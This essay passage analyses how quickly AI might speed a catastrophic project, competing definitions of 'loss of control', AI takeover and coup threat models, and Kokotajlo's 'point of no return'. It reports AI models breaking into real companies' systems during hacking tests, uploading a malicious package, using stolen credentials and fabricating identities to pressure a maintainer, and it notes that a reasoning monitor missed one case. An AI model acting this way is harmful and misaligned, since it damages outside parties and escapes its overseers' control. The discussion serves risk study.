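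Checking each stage matters more than dividing the task into stages. If k is 0.6, an AI that starts afresh at each stage loses the advantage of settling into the task. It would get an eight-hour stage right 72 per cent of the time. Without checks, it would get all 21 stages right about 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent if it had worked straight through.

Few checks are perfect. If the checker in the constant model misses one faulty stage in ten, the chance that all 21 accepted stages are sound falls from near certainty to about 62 per cent. In mathematics and much of software, a machine can easily check the work, which is one reason AI has advanced so fast there. With physical work, sometimes the only way to learn whether a stage succeeded is to carry on and see what happens.

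Retrying also works only if the AI sometimes succeeds. METR found that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of a little over two hours always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If one stage in twenty is of a kind the AI always fails, a project of 21 stages has only about a one-in-three chance of having no such stage.

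In practice, people do much of the checking. OpenAI reported that, over the six months to the summer of 2026, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Someone who depends on an AI because they lack expertise is badly placed to notice and correct its mistakes as an expert could.

### From hours of thought to days on the calendar

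A simple formula connects the two clocks:

calendar time = thinking hours / (speed × useful parallel copies) + waiting

"Thinking hours" are the hours of skilled human work the project needs, including repeats. "Speed" is how many of those hours one copy of the AI completes per hour of running. "Waiting" is the time that more or faster thinking cannot shorten. The formula assumes that waiting and thinking do not overlap; where they do, the project finishes sooner.

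In this example, which uses invented numbers, developing and licensing a vaccine requires 200,000 hours of thought (100 work-years) to design the vaccine, plan the trials, analyse the results and write the applications. It also requires 300 days of waiting for volunteers' immune systems to respond, for enough participants to be exposed to the infection for the trial to be informative, and for regulators to decide. The AI works at five times human speed.

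| Who does the thinking | Thinking | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people, full time | 730 days | 300 days | 1,030 days |
| 20 copies of the AI | 83 days | 300 days | 383 days |
| 200 copies | 8 days | 300 days | 308 days |
| 2,000 copies | 1 day | 300 days | 301 days |

Replacing the people with 20 copies of the AI saves nearly two years, but increasing the copies from 200 to 2,000 saves only a week. Once the thinking is fast, almost all the remaining time is spent waiting, so even an AI a million times smarter would take 300 days unless it found a way to reduce the waiting.

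The Covid-19 vaccines followed this pattern without much help from AI. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine in January 2020, within days of the virus's genome becoming public. American regulators authorised it for emergency use in December, about 11 months later, and gave it a full licence only in January 2022. Even the 11 months were unusually short, because companies overlapped stages of testing that they normally run in sequence and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. So some waiting that looks fixed depends on money, rules and how much risk people will accept.

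The word "useful" in the formula matters because extra copies cannot speed up steps that must be done in order. Suppose 10,000 of the 200,000 hours consist of steps that each need the result of the one before. At five times human speed, those steps take 83 days, so the project would finish no sooner with 2,000 copies than with 20. METR's debugging example is sequential in this way, whereas a search through a large number of documents can be divided among copies. Two projects with the same number of thinking hours can therefore take very different numbers of days.

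### What one person could pay for

When every copy is useful, running a hundred copies for an hour costs the same as running one for a hundred hours. Money therefore limits the total amount of thought a person can buy, and so how many copies they can keep running. In AISI's test of the simulated company network, GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour. At that price, running one copy all year costs about $96,000, and someone with $1 million could keep ten running for a year. The 200,000 hours of thought for the imaginary vaccine would take 40,000 hours of running time and cost $440,000.

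OpenAI's researchers spend more than that. OpenAI reported that in October 2026 its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. A year at the median rate would cost about $880,000, and a year at the higher rate $8.4 million. Many people in rich countries could pay for a few weeks at the median rate, but very few could pay for a year at the higher one.

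A person's attention is also limited. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once, and more than a tenth had at least 16, but these researchers are specialists in the work they delegate. Better models need less supervision. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active time to make a program run faster, using one of two randomly assigned AI models. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, though this was a single pilot on one task.

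The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test of six AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR let each model spend up to $10,000 a run and compared the results with human work costing about $2,500 for each one per cent of improvement. A dollar spent on AI achieved more than a dollar spent on people only up to a threshold, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. These models are older than the ones OpenAI's researchers now use, so the threshold is probably higher now. The result still suggests that the AI of mid-2026 could not turn a large budget into a proportionately large result.

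An AI did much better in a case from cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years without finding this attack. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. According to PostQuantum.com, HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

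That is roughly $1,700 an hour, about 150 times the hourly cost of GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's test. Some of the difference may be due to a higher price, but presumably many copies were also working at once. The waiting term was close to zero, since anyone with the mathematics and a computer can test such an attack immediately. The two years of review can't count as two work-years in the formula, because nobody counted the hours the reviewers spent. We also can't tell from a published success how many similar projects failed.

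With those reservations, the HAWK case is good evidence that one person with a strong AI can now do in days, for the price of an expensive car, some intellectual work that a community of specialists had not managed in years. The case was also about as favourable as the formula allows, because the work required building nothing and persuading nobody. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so its designers could simply withdraw it. If banks and governments had already built it into their systems, replacing it would have been slow, and the defenders would have faced most of the delay.

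### Whether thought or the world is the bottleneck

People who expect thinking to be the bottleneck believe that a much better mind would need less of everything else. Two leading contributors to the language-model contest told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. A better judge of ideas would skip many of those experiments, which would reduce waiting time as well as thinking time. OpenAI's researchers still believe they are better than AI at choosing what to try, but one of them told the company that he was not at all sure this would last.

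The waiting time in the formula depends on the method, and a clever planner would look for a method with less waiting. RAND's slowest scenario, heating the whole planet, needs heavy industry, but other methods might not. The possibility of a faster method is the best argument for a quick catastrophe, but also the hardest to test, because it concerns methods that nobody has found.

The strongest measurements of AI's effect on a whole organisation come from AI research itself. METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI and none of it to faster growth in computing power. It saw no major obstacle that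 would halt progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

Those who expect the world to be the bottleneck can cite the same report. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, while the company as a whole sped up by a factor of about two. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. If the guess were right, the gap between the two figures could be explained by AI making about half of the process of developing a new model 12 times as fast and leaving the other half unchanged. In that case, even infinitely fast AI could do little more than double the pace until it also took over some of the other half.

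OpenAI similarly predicts that, as agents take over the easily automated tasks, the tasks that are hardest to automate will fill more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck, along with computing power. Automation was uneven in its November figures, with agents succeeding at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

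AI research is fairly easy for a fast thinker to speed up, since the experiments run on computers the company owns. Most physical projects are slowed by deliveries, repairs, biology or weather, and by the need for other people to agree, help or at least not interfere. Tom Davidson's point that infrastructure takes years to roll out concerns these delays, and AI's own dependence on human labour adds to them. If AI has so far only doubled the pace in its most favourable industry, anyone who expects it to speed up a physical project a hundredfold ought to explain how these delays would shrink.

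Still, AI achieved a factor of two while it was mostly an assistant, and researchers had to read its output, decide what to do next and go home at night. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and once people are no longer needed at each step, some delays that now look fixed will turn out to have been caused by people. Removing those delays would make a bigger difference to work done wholly on computers than to work that requires handling physical materials. The case for days or weeks is already fairly good for computer work, but HAWK and METR's horizon provide very little evidence about physical work. A plan that needs 18 months of waiting can't succeed within the puzzle's one-year limit, however good the AI is.

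### Less time for everyone else

A short calendar time is dangerous in itself because it gives other people less time to notice and respond. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith gives considerable weight to people's ability to see that AI is going wrong and correct it. The faster events move, the fewer chances they have to do so. Carlsmith is concerned with AI that seeks power for itself, but people would also have less time to respond to a fast-moving human attacker.

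Suppose that outsiders would notice a project after 30 days and need another 60 to stop it. Shortening the project from a year to 100 days would not change the outcome, because they would still stop it in time. Shortening it by another 20 days would let it finish ten days before they could stop it. Speed therefore matters most when the project's length is close to the time outsiders need to respond, so an estimate of how long an attack takes is of little use without an estimate of how long it takes to stop one.

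OpenAI's response to a July 2026 incident gives some idea of that second number under good conditions. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its systems, and it imposed further restrictions on 7 August. OpenAI owned the machines, employed the experts and didn't need anyone's permission. Governments dealing with an unknown person in another country would have none of those advantages.

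The two parts of the formula also differ in how visible they are. Thinking on a computer leaves few traces that outsiders can see, except perhaps at the company whose AI the person is using. The project is easier to notice during the waiting, when orders arrive, equipment runs and strangers ask questions. An AI that shortens only the thinking might therefore leave defenders as much time to notice the project as before, while one that finds a method with less waiting shortens the period in which they are most likely to catch it.

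Defenders can also lengthen the wait on purpose. If suppliers of an essential item had to spend a month checking each new buyer, a buyer with two thousand copies of the best AI would wait as long as a buyer with no AI.

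## What it means to lose control of the future

Delaying an attack helps only while somebody can still stop it. Researchers call losing that ability "loss of control", but they disagree about how much control people must lose before the term applies. Some definitions arguably cover an AI that deletes one company's database, while others cover only disasters that would be extremely difficult to reverse.

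Human extinction and existential catastrophe can happen without AI. Bostrom and Toby Ord define an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's long-term potential, and Sienicki and Sienicki describe two ways this could happen without extinction. In an irreversible collapse, people permanently lose the ability to rebuild a viable civilization. In permanent disempowerment, they lose all meaningful influence over where civilization is heading and every realistic way of regaining it, though they may still be healthy and rich. Handing decisions to AI is not permanent disempowerment as long as people can take those decisions back.

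Official definitions of loss of control concern AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, uses the term when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which quotes and adopts this definition, adds that control could be impossible to regain even if humanity survived. People might live indefinitely under an arrangement they hated and could not change.

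The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower bar for loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, observe that a literal reading of this definition could include existing AI. For example, a coding AI wiped a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. They doubt that the code's drafters meant to include such cases.

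Stix and colleagues prefer a scale with three degrees. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. The lowest degree, "deviation", which they don't regard as loss of control, covers harm that is easy to contain and costs less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from American disaster planning. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fit this description. The other four end in extinction, which counts as "strict" loss of control because it is total and permanent.

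The scale is meant to measure both how badly people suffer and how hard the harm is to stop, but Stix and colleagues use the same economic estimate for both. They put the cost of extinction at $550 trillion, roughly five years of the world's output. A dictatorship with a growing economy would score close to zero, however long it lasted. They also leave out human disempowerment because its effects are so uncertain. The scale is therefore useful for comparing disasters, but it is a poor measure of who holds power.

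Other researchers focus on power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises Bales's account of three ways AI could disempower people: AI systems might rule over them, take away their means of getting what they want, or come to play the main part in deciding humanity's future. An AI with firm political control would do the first and probably the third, even if it treated its subjects well.

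People could also lose control gradually. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described "gradual disempowerment", in which the economy, culture and the state each become less responsive to what people want because the incentives that tied them to people weaken. A company replaces its staff with AI because AI is cheaper. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to keep workers healthy, educated or content. Each step may seem beneficial to the people who take it, and all of this can happen without any AI disobeying anyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement by AI scientists, counts it as loss of control both when people passively give up control and when AI systems actively undermine it.

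### Different definitions, different probabilities

People often asked Paul Christiano for the chance of a really bad outcome from AI. His answer depended on which outcome they meant, so in 2023 he published several probabilities. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| People build AI that takes over | 15% |
| AI takes over, whether people or earlier AI systems built it | 22% |
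| Most people die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

The 20 per cent consists of 11 per cent from AI takeover and 9 per cent from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism. He expected nearly all takeovers to come within those ten years, so on his figures about half would leave most people alive at the end of the decade. The 46 per cent is the sum of 22 per cent for takeover, 9 per cent for other mass deaths and 15 per cent for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia.

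If a person killed billions with an obedient AI, those deaths would belong in the 9 per cent, as would deaths from any war. "Most" also means more than half, so some people could survive. Christiano labelled the 9 per cent "extinction" when he added up his total, and later told a reader that he had been imprecise. He warned that his numbers change from day to day and deserve about half a significant figure. The difference between 20 and 22 per cent is therefore not meaningful. The 46 per cent estimate is higher than the 20 per cent one largely because it is for a different outcome.

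Matthew Barnett made a similar distinction in a comment on *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, a 2023 online discussion. He put the chance that AI suddenly takes over and quickly kills everyone in the single digits of percent. His estimate for extinction or disempowerment from any cause was higher, especially over very long periods.

A survey can hide these differences by putting two outcomes in one question, as the 2023 survey of AI researchers did. In February 2026 the organisers of a meeting on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 per cent and the range was 5 to 95. Most of them work on these risks, so a broader group would probably have given lower figures.

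Their comments show that they had different outcomes in mind. One put extinction below 10 per cent and thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans in their present form were gone. A third counted only futures in which few or none of our values survived. Quoting the 25 per cent as a forecast of extinction is therefore misleading, because it mostly reflects views about these other outcomes.

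### Control by whom

Suppose one person uses AI to seize power over every government, and nobody dies. The international report's definition does not apply, because a human is in charge and the AI does as it is told, but nearly everyone has lost any say in how the world is run.

Chin and colleagues can describe this better because they define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense always belongs to somebody, and it exists at different levels. The new ruler gains a great deal of it. Everyone else loses the ability to change the law, though they may still make everyday choices such as what to eat.

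In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the organisation Forethought examined AI-enabled coups. People who seized power in the past needed soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going, and a coup could fail if enough of them refused. If AI can do those jobs, their refusal matters less. The researchers were most worried about AI workforces loyal to a leader rather than to the law, secret loyalties built into AI before others deploy it, and a small group's exclusive access to the strongest systems.

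All of these favour people who already run an AI company or a state. A lone outsider using the same AI as everybody else has none of them, so the person in the thought experiment is badly placed to rule the world, and much worse placed than someone inside a leading laboratory.

Seizing power also has different requirements from killing everyone. A ruler doesn't have to reach the last isolated communities, but needs people who obey, or machines that replace them, for as long as the regime lasts.

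The definitions therefore sort the outcomes in quite different ways:

| What counts as the loss | One person kills everyone with an obedient AI | One person seizes power and nobody dies | Human influence slowly fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Yes | No | No |
| Destruction of humanity's long-term potential | Yes | Only if it is permanent | Only if it is permanent |
| AI outside anyone's control, at extreme cost or for good | No | No | Only if nobody can direct the AI |
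| People's ability to set and achieve goals | Yes | Yes, for nearly everyone | Yes, by degrees |

The first column covers the murderous individual, who could kill everyone without any loss of control as the international report defines it, because the AI would obey its user throughout. The definition is meant to cover dangers that come from AI escaping human direction, so a government that prepared only for those would miss this one. The two dangers can overlap. The Singapore statement recognises that people might deliberately release highly autonomous AI, and someone who did so with murderous instructions and no way to recall it would be causing a loss of control on purpose.

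Whether a seizure of power is an existential catastrophe depends on how long it lasts. One reader of Christiano's figures imagined a thousand years of tyranny under an immortal dictator, followed by a recovery. Some forty generations would live and die under that regime, yet it can still count as temporary under a definition based on the very long run, because humanity's long-term potential might be almost undiminished.

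Concern about people using AI to seize power has grown among those who work on existential risk. In the February survey, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted the field to put more effort into the risk of AI-enabled takeover by humans, while respondents overall leaned slightly towards less effort on the risk of takeover by misaligned AI. One critic pointed out that the organisers had invited people with similar views and had promoted essays that argued for this priority. The organisers replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the essays.

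### Four break-ins by Claude

The definitions are easier to compare using a real case. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that four of its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during hacking tests built by another company. The instructions told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet by mistake.

Anthropic gave its fullest account in September. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copying user data and deleting records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company and stopped when it realised the target was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 attacked third parties after being unable to abort its task.

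Anthropic was most worried about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the repository's defences removed the package after about an hour.

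None of these incidents came close to extinction or an existential catastrophe. They don't meet the international report's definition either, because Anthropic regained control easily by stopping all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. On the scale used by Stix and colleagues, the incidents are almost certainly deviations, though nobody has published an estimate of what they cost.

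Broader definitions do cover them. A bill two US senators introduced in 2025 would count it as a loss of control when an AI operates beyond its intended scope, as these models plainly did. The EU code is harder to apply because the models were pursuing their assigned task and nobody had told them which systems were off limits. One could argue that Anthropic had directed them badly rather than lost the ability to direct them.

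The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, defines warning levels from 0 to 5 in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. At Level 5, control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrective measures don't work. The institute's August 2026 paper, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, applies the levels to the three Claude incidents then known, a break-in by OpenAI models, and a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute. It places them at Level 2, which covers sporadic incidents outside the laboratory.

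That rating is debatable for the British test. In that test, a Mythos 5 agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The think tank found three of its seven warning signs in the case: deception, manipulation and acquiring resources without permission. It lists three signs in a single case as one feature of Level 4, along with widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. Presumably a case needs several of those features to reach Level 4, but the think tank doesn't explain how many.

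Chin and colleagues' framework is more useful for finding what went wrong. It divides staying in control into sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Anthropic could decide and intervene within a day, but it failed at sensing. It did not find the earliest incident, from January, until August. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions either, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

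Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause of the incidents. In July it thought they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

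Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide evidence, no coordination between them and no goal beyond the assigned task. It has since added monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen, and these reliably caught such behaviour in tests. But another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two later models still did so about 30 per cent of the time. These are Anthropic's findings about its own products, and METR has agreed to investigate independently.

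The incidents are therefore fairly good evidence that a company can lose track of what its AI is doing for months, but weak evidence that people are losing control of the future. A lone attacker's AI could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed, but it might also do things the attacker never wanted and expose the plan.

### Whether anyone ever had control

Some writers object that people can't lose control of the future because they have never had it. Nobody planned the Industrial Revolution or chose the languages that billions of people speak. One respondent to the February survey asked how much control most people have over their time even today.

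People can still correct a course that nobody planned. Drivers burned leaded petrol for about a century, although doctors warned early on that lead was poisonous. Governments were slow and the industry resisted, but by 2021 every country had stopped selling it for ordinary cars. Although no one controlled the whole process, it worked because people could find out about the harm, argue for a change and make the change work.

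On this view, losing control of the future means losing the ability to correct serious mistakes. Sienicki and Sienicki take nearly the same view, since they make disempowerment depend on whether people can restore their influence. This view also explains why complete control would be undesirable. If one generation could permanently determine the future exactly as it wished, later generations could not correct its mistakes.

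People can still correct much of what happens with AI. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that export controls already work as a kill switch for leading models, though one with serious due-process problems.

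This kind of kill switch works on models that companies run on their own computers, but not on open-weight models that people have already downloaded. It also gives its holder a great deal of power. A government that could turn off everyone's AI except its own would be well protected against a runaway model, but it would also have the kind of exclusive access that worries the researchers at Forethought.

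So it matters who can correct mistakes. Under a dictator, people can correct only what the dictator agrees is a mistake. With gradual disempowerment, they might keep the legal right to change course while using it becomes more harmful. For instance, a country might be free to switch off the AI that runs its hospitals and power stations, but thousands of patients would die if it did. In the international report's terms, this would probably be "extremely costly" and count as a loss of control, although a desperate enough government could still switch the AI off.

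## The point of no return as the date that matters

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo proposes that people plan around the point of no return, the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it much. For example, if a country's hospitals rely on AI so heavily that switching it off would kill thousands of people, the country would have done better to act before they relied on it. Kokotajlo thought the point of no return could come years before anyone deploys a superhuman AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, published the essay in October 2020.

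He kept having to explain the idea to people planning their careers. Someone who expects an AI takeover in 15 years might think there is time for a five-year doctorate and then ten years of useful research. If the point of no return is six years away, they would have only one year for useful research after the doctorate.

Kokotajlo gives three examples in which it is already too late, although no AI holds political power. In one, a company has a contained superhuman AI that nobody knows how to align. Rivals will soon have their own versions and will deploy them, because there isn't time to convince the rivals of the danger. Only another unaligned AI could oppose those systems, although the AI conquest might still take years.

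In another scenario, no single AI is very powerful, but weak ones spread through the economy and improve much faster than the methods for making them safe. They earn so much money that any attempt to slow AI development meets too much political opposition to succeed. People wish they had done the safety research sooner, or built a political movement while the opposition was weaker.

The last example needs even less capable AI, good at almost nothing except persuasion. Powerful factions have more money and data than the people worried about AI, so they have better persuasion tools. Politics becomes so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. Or the worried people fall out with one another or get worse at seeking the truth.

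Only the first example involves an AI that could defeat humanity. In the other two, people could still turn everything off if enough of them wanted to, so saying it is too late is a prediction about politics. Such predictions are often wrong, and seemingly immovable opposition to a shutdown can collapse after one bad accident. These two examples are therefore less convincing as points of no return.

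Toby Ord has made a similar point about existential risk in general. The effects of climate change are so delayed that people could pass the point of no return long before the worst damage. Ord therefore recommends focusing on "the time when you can do something about it" instead of when the disaster happens.

Swoboda and colleagues reach a related conclusion about "checkpoints", moments when people could still choose to prevent catastrophe. They presume that nearly everyone expects some checkpoints and that people disagree about which ones offer a real opportunity. They are not convinced by any checkpoint after superintelligence is developed, including the last one, where people notice that the AI is a threat and turn it off. If they are right, anyone relying on the off switch runs out of time when superintelligence arrives, even if it behaves well for years afterwards.

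### World output as a late warning

In 2020, people commonly dated the arrival of powerful AI by its effect on the economy. Cotra defined it as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. Another popular milestone was the first year in which gross world product, the combined output of all countries, doubles. Kokotajlo argued against such measures in December 2020.

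His main argument is that AI's abilities would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, each after a delay. Different abilities might cause each one, and the delays might differ too. Anyone who expects both to happen at about the same time has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays are similar.

Suppose that AI good enough to transform the economy appears in 2030, but companies need six years to build the factories and robots, so growth speeds up in 2036. AI good enough to win control of a major state appears in 2032 and needs only a year to do it. The point of no return then comes in 2033, three years before anything unusual appears in the economic figures.

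Kokotajlo had several reasons to think this order plausible. To replace workers across the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than they are, but a single AI that guides a political faction might be worth a million dollars a day. New products take time to design, test and manufacture, whereas conquest can be quick, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An unaligned AI might bring about the point of no return without seizing power, by persuading powerful people to keep ignoring the small group warning about it. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI off the market, so that it would do little for economic growth.

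He also noted that European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world growth did not really pick up until about 1850. A commenter replied that growth was already unusual by 1700, at least in Europe. Britain's population grew by about 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast for the time, and by 0.39 per cent a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo conceded that the history supported him less than he had thought. He also agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, and that the share prices of AI companies would be better still, though not good. He had never claimed to know whether the point of no return or the speed-up in growth would come first, and he allowed that the point of no return might come years later.

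In one of his scenarios, the tools for an existential catastrophe spread and somebody uses them on purpose, which is close to the case of the lone attacker. He wrote that dozens of actors could already cause such a catastrophe, while none could speed up the world's growth. "Dozens" looks too high if the catastrophe has to be extinction, since RAND's team doubted that even all the world's nuclear warheads would kill everyone. But the comparison is sound for one person with an AI, who needs a single capable system rather than an economy full of them, so economic output could look ordinary on the day of the attack. A plan that needed huge numbers of robots or a lot of heavy industry would probably show up in the output figures, because somebody would have to build the machinery first.

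### Putting a number on influence

Kokotajlo did not give a formula, but his idea is easy to make exact. A group's influence at a given date can be defined as:

influence = (chance of a good outcome if the group starts doing its best on that date) − (chance if it never acts)

The group's point of no return is the date after which its influence stays below some chosen fraction of what it is today.

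In this invented example, the chance of a good outcome is 60 per cent if nobody acts. A government that did its best from today would raise it to 90 per cent, so its influence is 30 percentage points. A small research group could raise the chance from 60 to 62 per cent.

| When the group starts | Government's influence (points) | Research group's influence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 30 | 2.0 |
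| In 1 year | 28 | 1.2 |
| In 2 years | 24 | 0.9 |
| In 3 years | 18 | 0.4 |
| In 4 years | 12 | 0.1 |
| In 5 years | 5 | 0.1 |
| In 6 years | 2 | 0.0 |

If the chosen fraction is a half, the research group passes its point of no return by year 2 and the government by year 4. If the fraction is a tenth, they pass it by year 4 and year 6. Two people who agree on every number in the table could therefore give dates four years apart, if one uses a half and the research group and the other uses a tenth and the government.

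The table also helps with the career question. Someone in the research group who leaves for five years of training comes back with a twentieth of the influence, so the training would have to make them 20 times as effective to be worth it. Two years of training would only have to make them a little over twice as effective.

A government can still do a lot of good after the point of no return. In year 5 it has lost five sixths of its influence, but it can still do more than twice as much good as the research group could ever have done. If the bad outcome is the death of 8 billion people, lowering its probability by five percentage points saves 400 million lives on average, so a government that gave up because it was "too late" would be making a terrible mistake.

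The definition needs the words "stays below" because influence can rise as well as fall. A group that knows too little to help today may know enough in three years, and political will comes and goes. Influence also disappears once a good outcome is certain, so the definition must also require that a bad outcome is still fairly likely.

"Doing its best" has to mean the best plan the group could realistically find and carry out. Otherwise it would never be too late, because in principle somebody could type out the code for a perfectly safe superintelligence tomorrow.

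The definition of "a good outcome" must also account for every route to disaster. A government that blocks one weapon but drives the attacker to another that is just as deadly has not influenced the outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly recommend judging safety measures by their effect on the total risk, because preventing some catastrophes changes the mix of those that remain.

Some campaigners think this effort over dates is unnecessary. *Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025), written by the leader of PauseAI US, argues that the risk has been too high and too close for at least two years, and that most new forecasts make no difference to anyone with a strong intervention. PauseAI US wants an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI until it is safe to continue. Elmore's argument seems right for a group whose best plan is the same at every date, but a group choosing between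 a six-month plan and a six-year plan needs to know roughly how long it has.

### A falling ball and a net

The most searching criticism of the idea came from a reader's review of Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* on the online forum LessWrong. The reviewer agreed that something has to be prevented before it happens, but was annoyed that Kokotajlo seemed to treat the point of no return as a fact about the world when, in the reviewer's opinion, it is a fact about somebody's plans.

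The reviewer's example is a falling one-kilogram ball. When it becomes too late to stop the ball from hitting the ground depends on what there is to catch it with. Each second, the ball gains 9.8 units of momentum (mass in kilograms times speed in metres per second). If a net can catch a ball with up to X units, the point of no return is X/9.8 seconds after the ball starts to fall. A net that can catch 19.6 units works for the first two seconds, and one twice as strong works for four, provided the ball is still in the air. Because the point of no return depends on the strength of the net, it would make no sense to work it out first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

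The reviewer also doubted that any single moment would stand out, since people lost some influence over AI when OpenAI launched, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything in 1960 to work on alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. A future historian could date an AI takeover but not the loss of influence. The reviewer thought that somebody as pessimistic as Kokotajlo ought to believe most of the loss had already happened.

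Kokotajlo replied that he had defined the point of no return relative to a "we", which could be a group or even one person with some current influence. He had also meant the loss to be measured from the influence people have now, ignoring any they lost in earlier years, so the point comes when "what little influence we have left mostly dries up". His essay did mention that the loss might be gradual and might have begun years ago, but the reviewer complained that he added this as an afterthought when it was the underlying reality.

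The objection about the net is correct, and Kokotajlo's reply largely accepts it. There is no single point of no return, and a forecast like "the point of no return is 2029" means very little unless it specifies a group, a means of acting and a fraction. But planners can avoid the problem by working out a separate date for each net they might buy.

The objection about gradual loss is weaker. A half-life is useful even though a radioactive substance doesn't run out on any particular day, and a date can be useful in the same way. But if the decline is smooth, the date contains less information than the whole curve, and the day after it is hardly different from the day before.

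In *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* (2023), Rose Hadshar imagines all the decisions that will affect how advanced AI turns out, spread over time, with some more important than others and some easier to influence. "Crunch time" is a period when many of the important decisions come close together. It could last a day or five years. There could also be several such periods, or none, with people's influence slowly declining instead. Crunch time could also come at different times for government officials and for the staff of AI companies.

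Hadshar points out that people may never be confident that they are in such a period, especially if only one AI company knows the key facts. This practical difficulty may matter more than the philosophical one. Everyone would know if an AI had openly taken over, but a group could pass its point of no return without noticing and spend years on a plan that can no longer work.

### When it is too late to stop one person

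Kokotajlo later added that forecasts about AI should concern the points of no return that AI causes, while a decision such as whether to go to graduate school should also account for other risks, such as nuclear war and pandemics. A murderer's attack using AI counts as caused by AI if it would have been impossible without the AI.

Suppose that a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model on 1 January 2030, so that anyone can download it. A person who wants everyone dead prepares for a year and then, on 1 January 2031, takes a step after which nobody can prevent billions of deaths. These dates and delays are invented.

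| Who could prevent it, and how | Time needed | Last useful starting date |
|---|---|---|
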